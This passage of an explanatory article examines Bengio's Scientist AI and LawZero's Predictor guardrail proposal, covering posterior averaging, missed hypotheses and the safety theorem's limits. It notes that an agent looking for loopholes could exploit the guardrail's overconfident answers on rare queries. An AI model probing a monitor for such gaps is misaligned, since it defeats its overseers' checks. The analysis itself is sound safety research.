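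Bengio points out in a 2024 post that if the same network proposes and checks actions, any hypothesis it lacks is missing from both steps. Such a system couldn't deliberately exploit a danger it had no hypothesis about, although it could still cause harm by accident. This doesn't help when the guardrail checks a separately trained agent, which may have hypotheses that the guardrail lacks.

### The Scientist AI and its successors

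The 2025 proposal describes a *Scientist AI*, a system intended to explain the world without pursuing goals in it. A world model would generate causal theories in proportion to their posterior weights, and an inference machine would answer questions by averaging over those theories. The proposal would use the system as a guardrail for other AI systems. The short-term plan is to adapt existing language models to estimate risks and give brief explanations. The long-term plan is to train a system from scratch, to avoid copying human goals from a model trained to imitate people.

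Proponents of this approach expect the system's answers to approach the exact Bayesian probabilities as computing power grows, because the training objective has a single best solution. They acknowledge that researchers have tried these inference methods only in particular domains, on theories short enough to be generated by a network much smaller than those of frontier AI systems.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), from the Montréal research organisation LawZero, gives a more formal account. It describes a "Predictor" that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X", so it doesn't have to treat every claim as a fact. An "Explainer" suggests relevant unobserved statements, such as the steps of an argument, and the system can average its answer over several sets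 of these. This focuses the calculation on a few useful statements, but the average may miss a danger that the Explainer never suggests.

The guardrail in this design uses the posterior average rather than a cautious hypothesis. It withholds an answer if releasing the answer would raise the estimated log-odds of harm by at least a chosen amount. Suppose someone applied the same rule to the higher temperature at the plant, and the current temperature had a harm probability of 0.001 under both A and B. After 200 routine tests, the average would put the increase in log-odds at about 0.11, when the true increase is about 6.1. More computation wouldn't correct this error, because 0.11 is the exact Bayesian answer for the class in the plant example. The paper assumes that its own class contains a correct causal model.

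Bengio and colleagues also define a form of caution about approximation errors. For example, the Predictor fails if it gives a query a probability below 0.05 when the exact posterior probability is above 0.10. They prove that the share of such failures among the queries met in deployment tends to zero as training continues. This result follows largely from their assumption that the Predictor converges to the exact posterior on nearly all those queries. After any finite amount of training, the Predictor can still give overconfident answers to rare queries, and an agent looking for loopholes would tend to find those queries.

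The main safety theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose use behind the guardrail would raise the risk of harm too much. The bound is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training loss, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase that fraction. The paper argues that the fraction is tiny when harm requires many coordinated errors. In its example, a chatbot harms 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 messages to each. If the errors were independent and each had probability 0.01, the probability of all 10,000 would be $10^{-20{,}000}$.

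The theorem doesn't assume independence. This matters because leaving out one hypothesis that explains why all the messages are dangerous could cause all 10,000 errors at once. If training missed that hypothesis one time in a hundred, the probability of the whole pattern would be about 0.01. According to the paper, nobody can directly calculate either factor in practice. Tests could refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare by finding many of them, but failing to find any wouldn't confirm it.

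The 2026 paper sets out requirements for such a system but not a finished design, and it does not specify how to label claims and facts. A limited search found no experiment published by October 2026 that tests a cautious-hypothesis check beyond toy problems. The slot-machine simulation is the closest test, but it used exact weights, so it gives no evidence about missing hypotheses.

The same search found only indirect evidence on how well amortised samplers cover a posterior. *Particle GFlowNets* (2026) tests them on a regression problem in which the hypotheses are sets of relevant variables. The variables are highly correlated, so several sets can explain the data well. A new version of the GFlowNet consistently outperforms the standard one when there are few observations, but its computational advantage shrinks as the number of observations grows, because scoring each set takes more computation.

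The comparison measures how well the sampled sets predict held-out data, not how much of the posterior they cover. A sampler could score well and still miss an important warning. If A, B and C all predict the held-out data equally well, losing B and C doesn't change the score, but it lowers the estimated harm probability under the product rule from 0.30 to 0.01.
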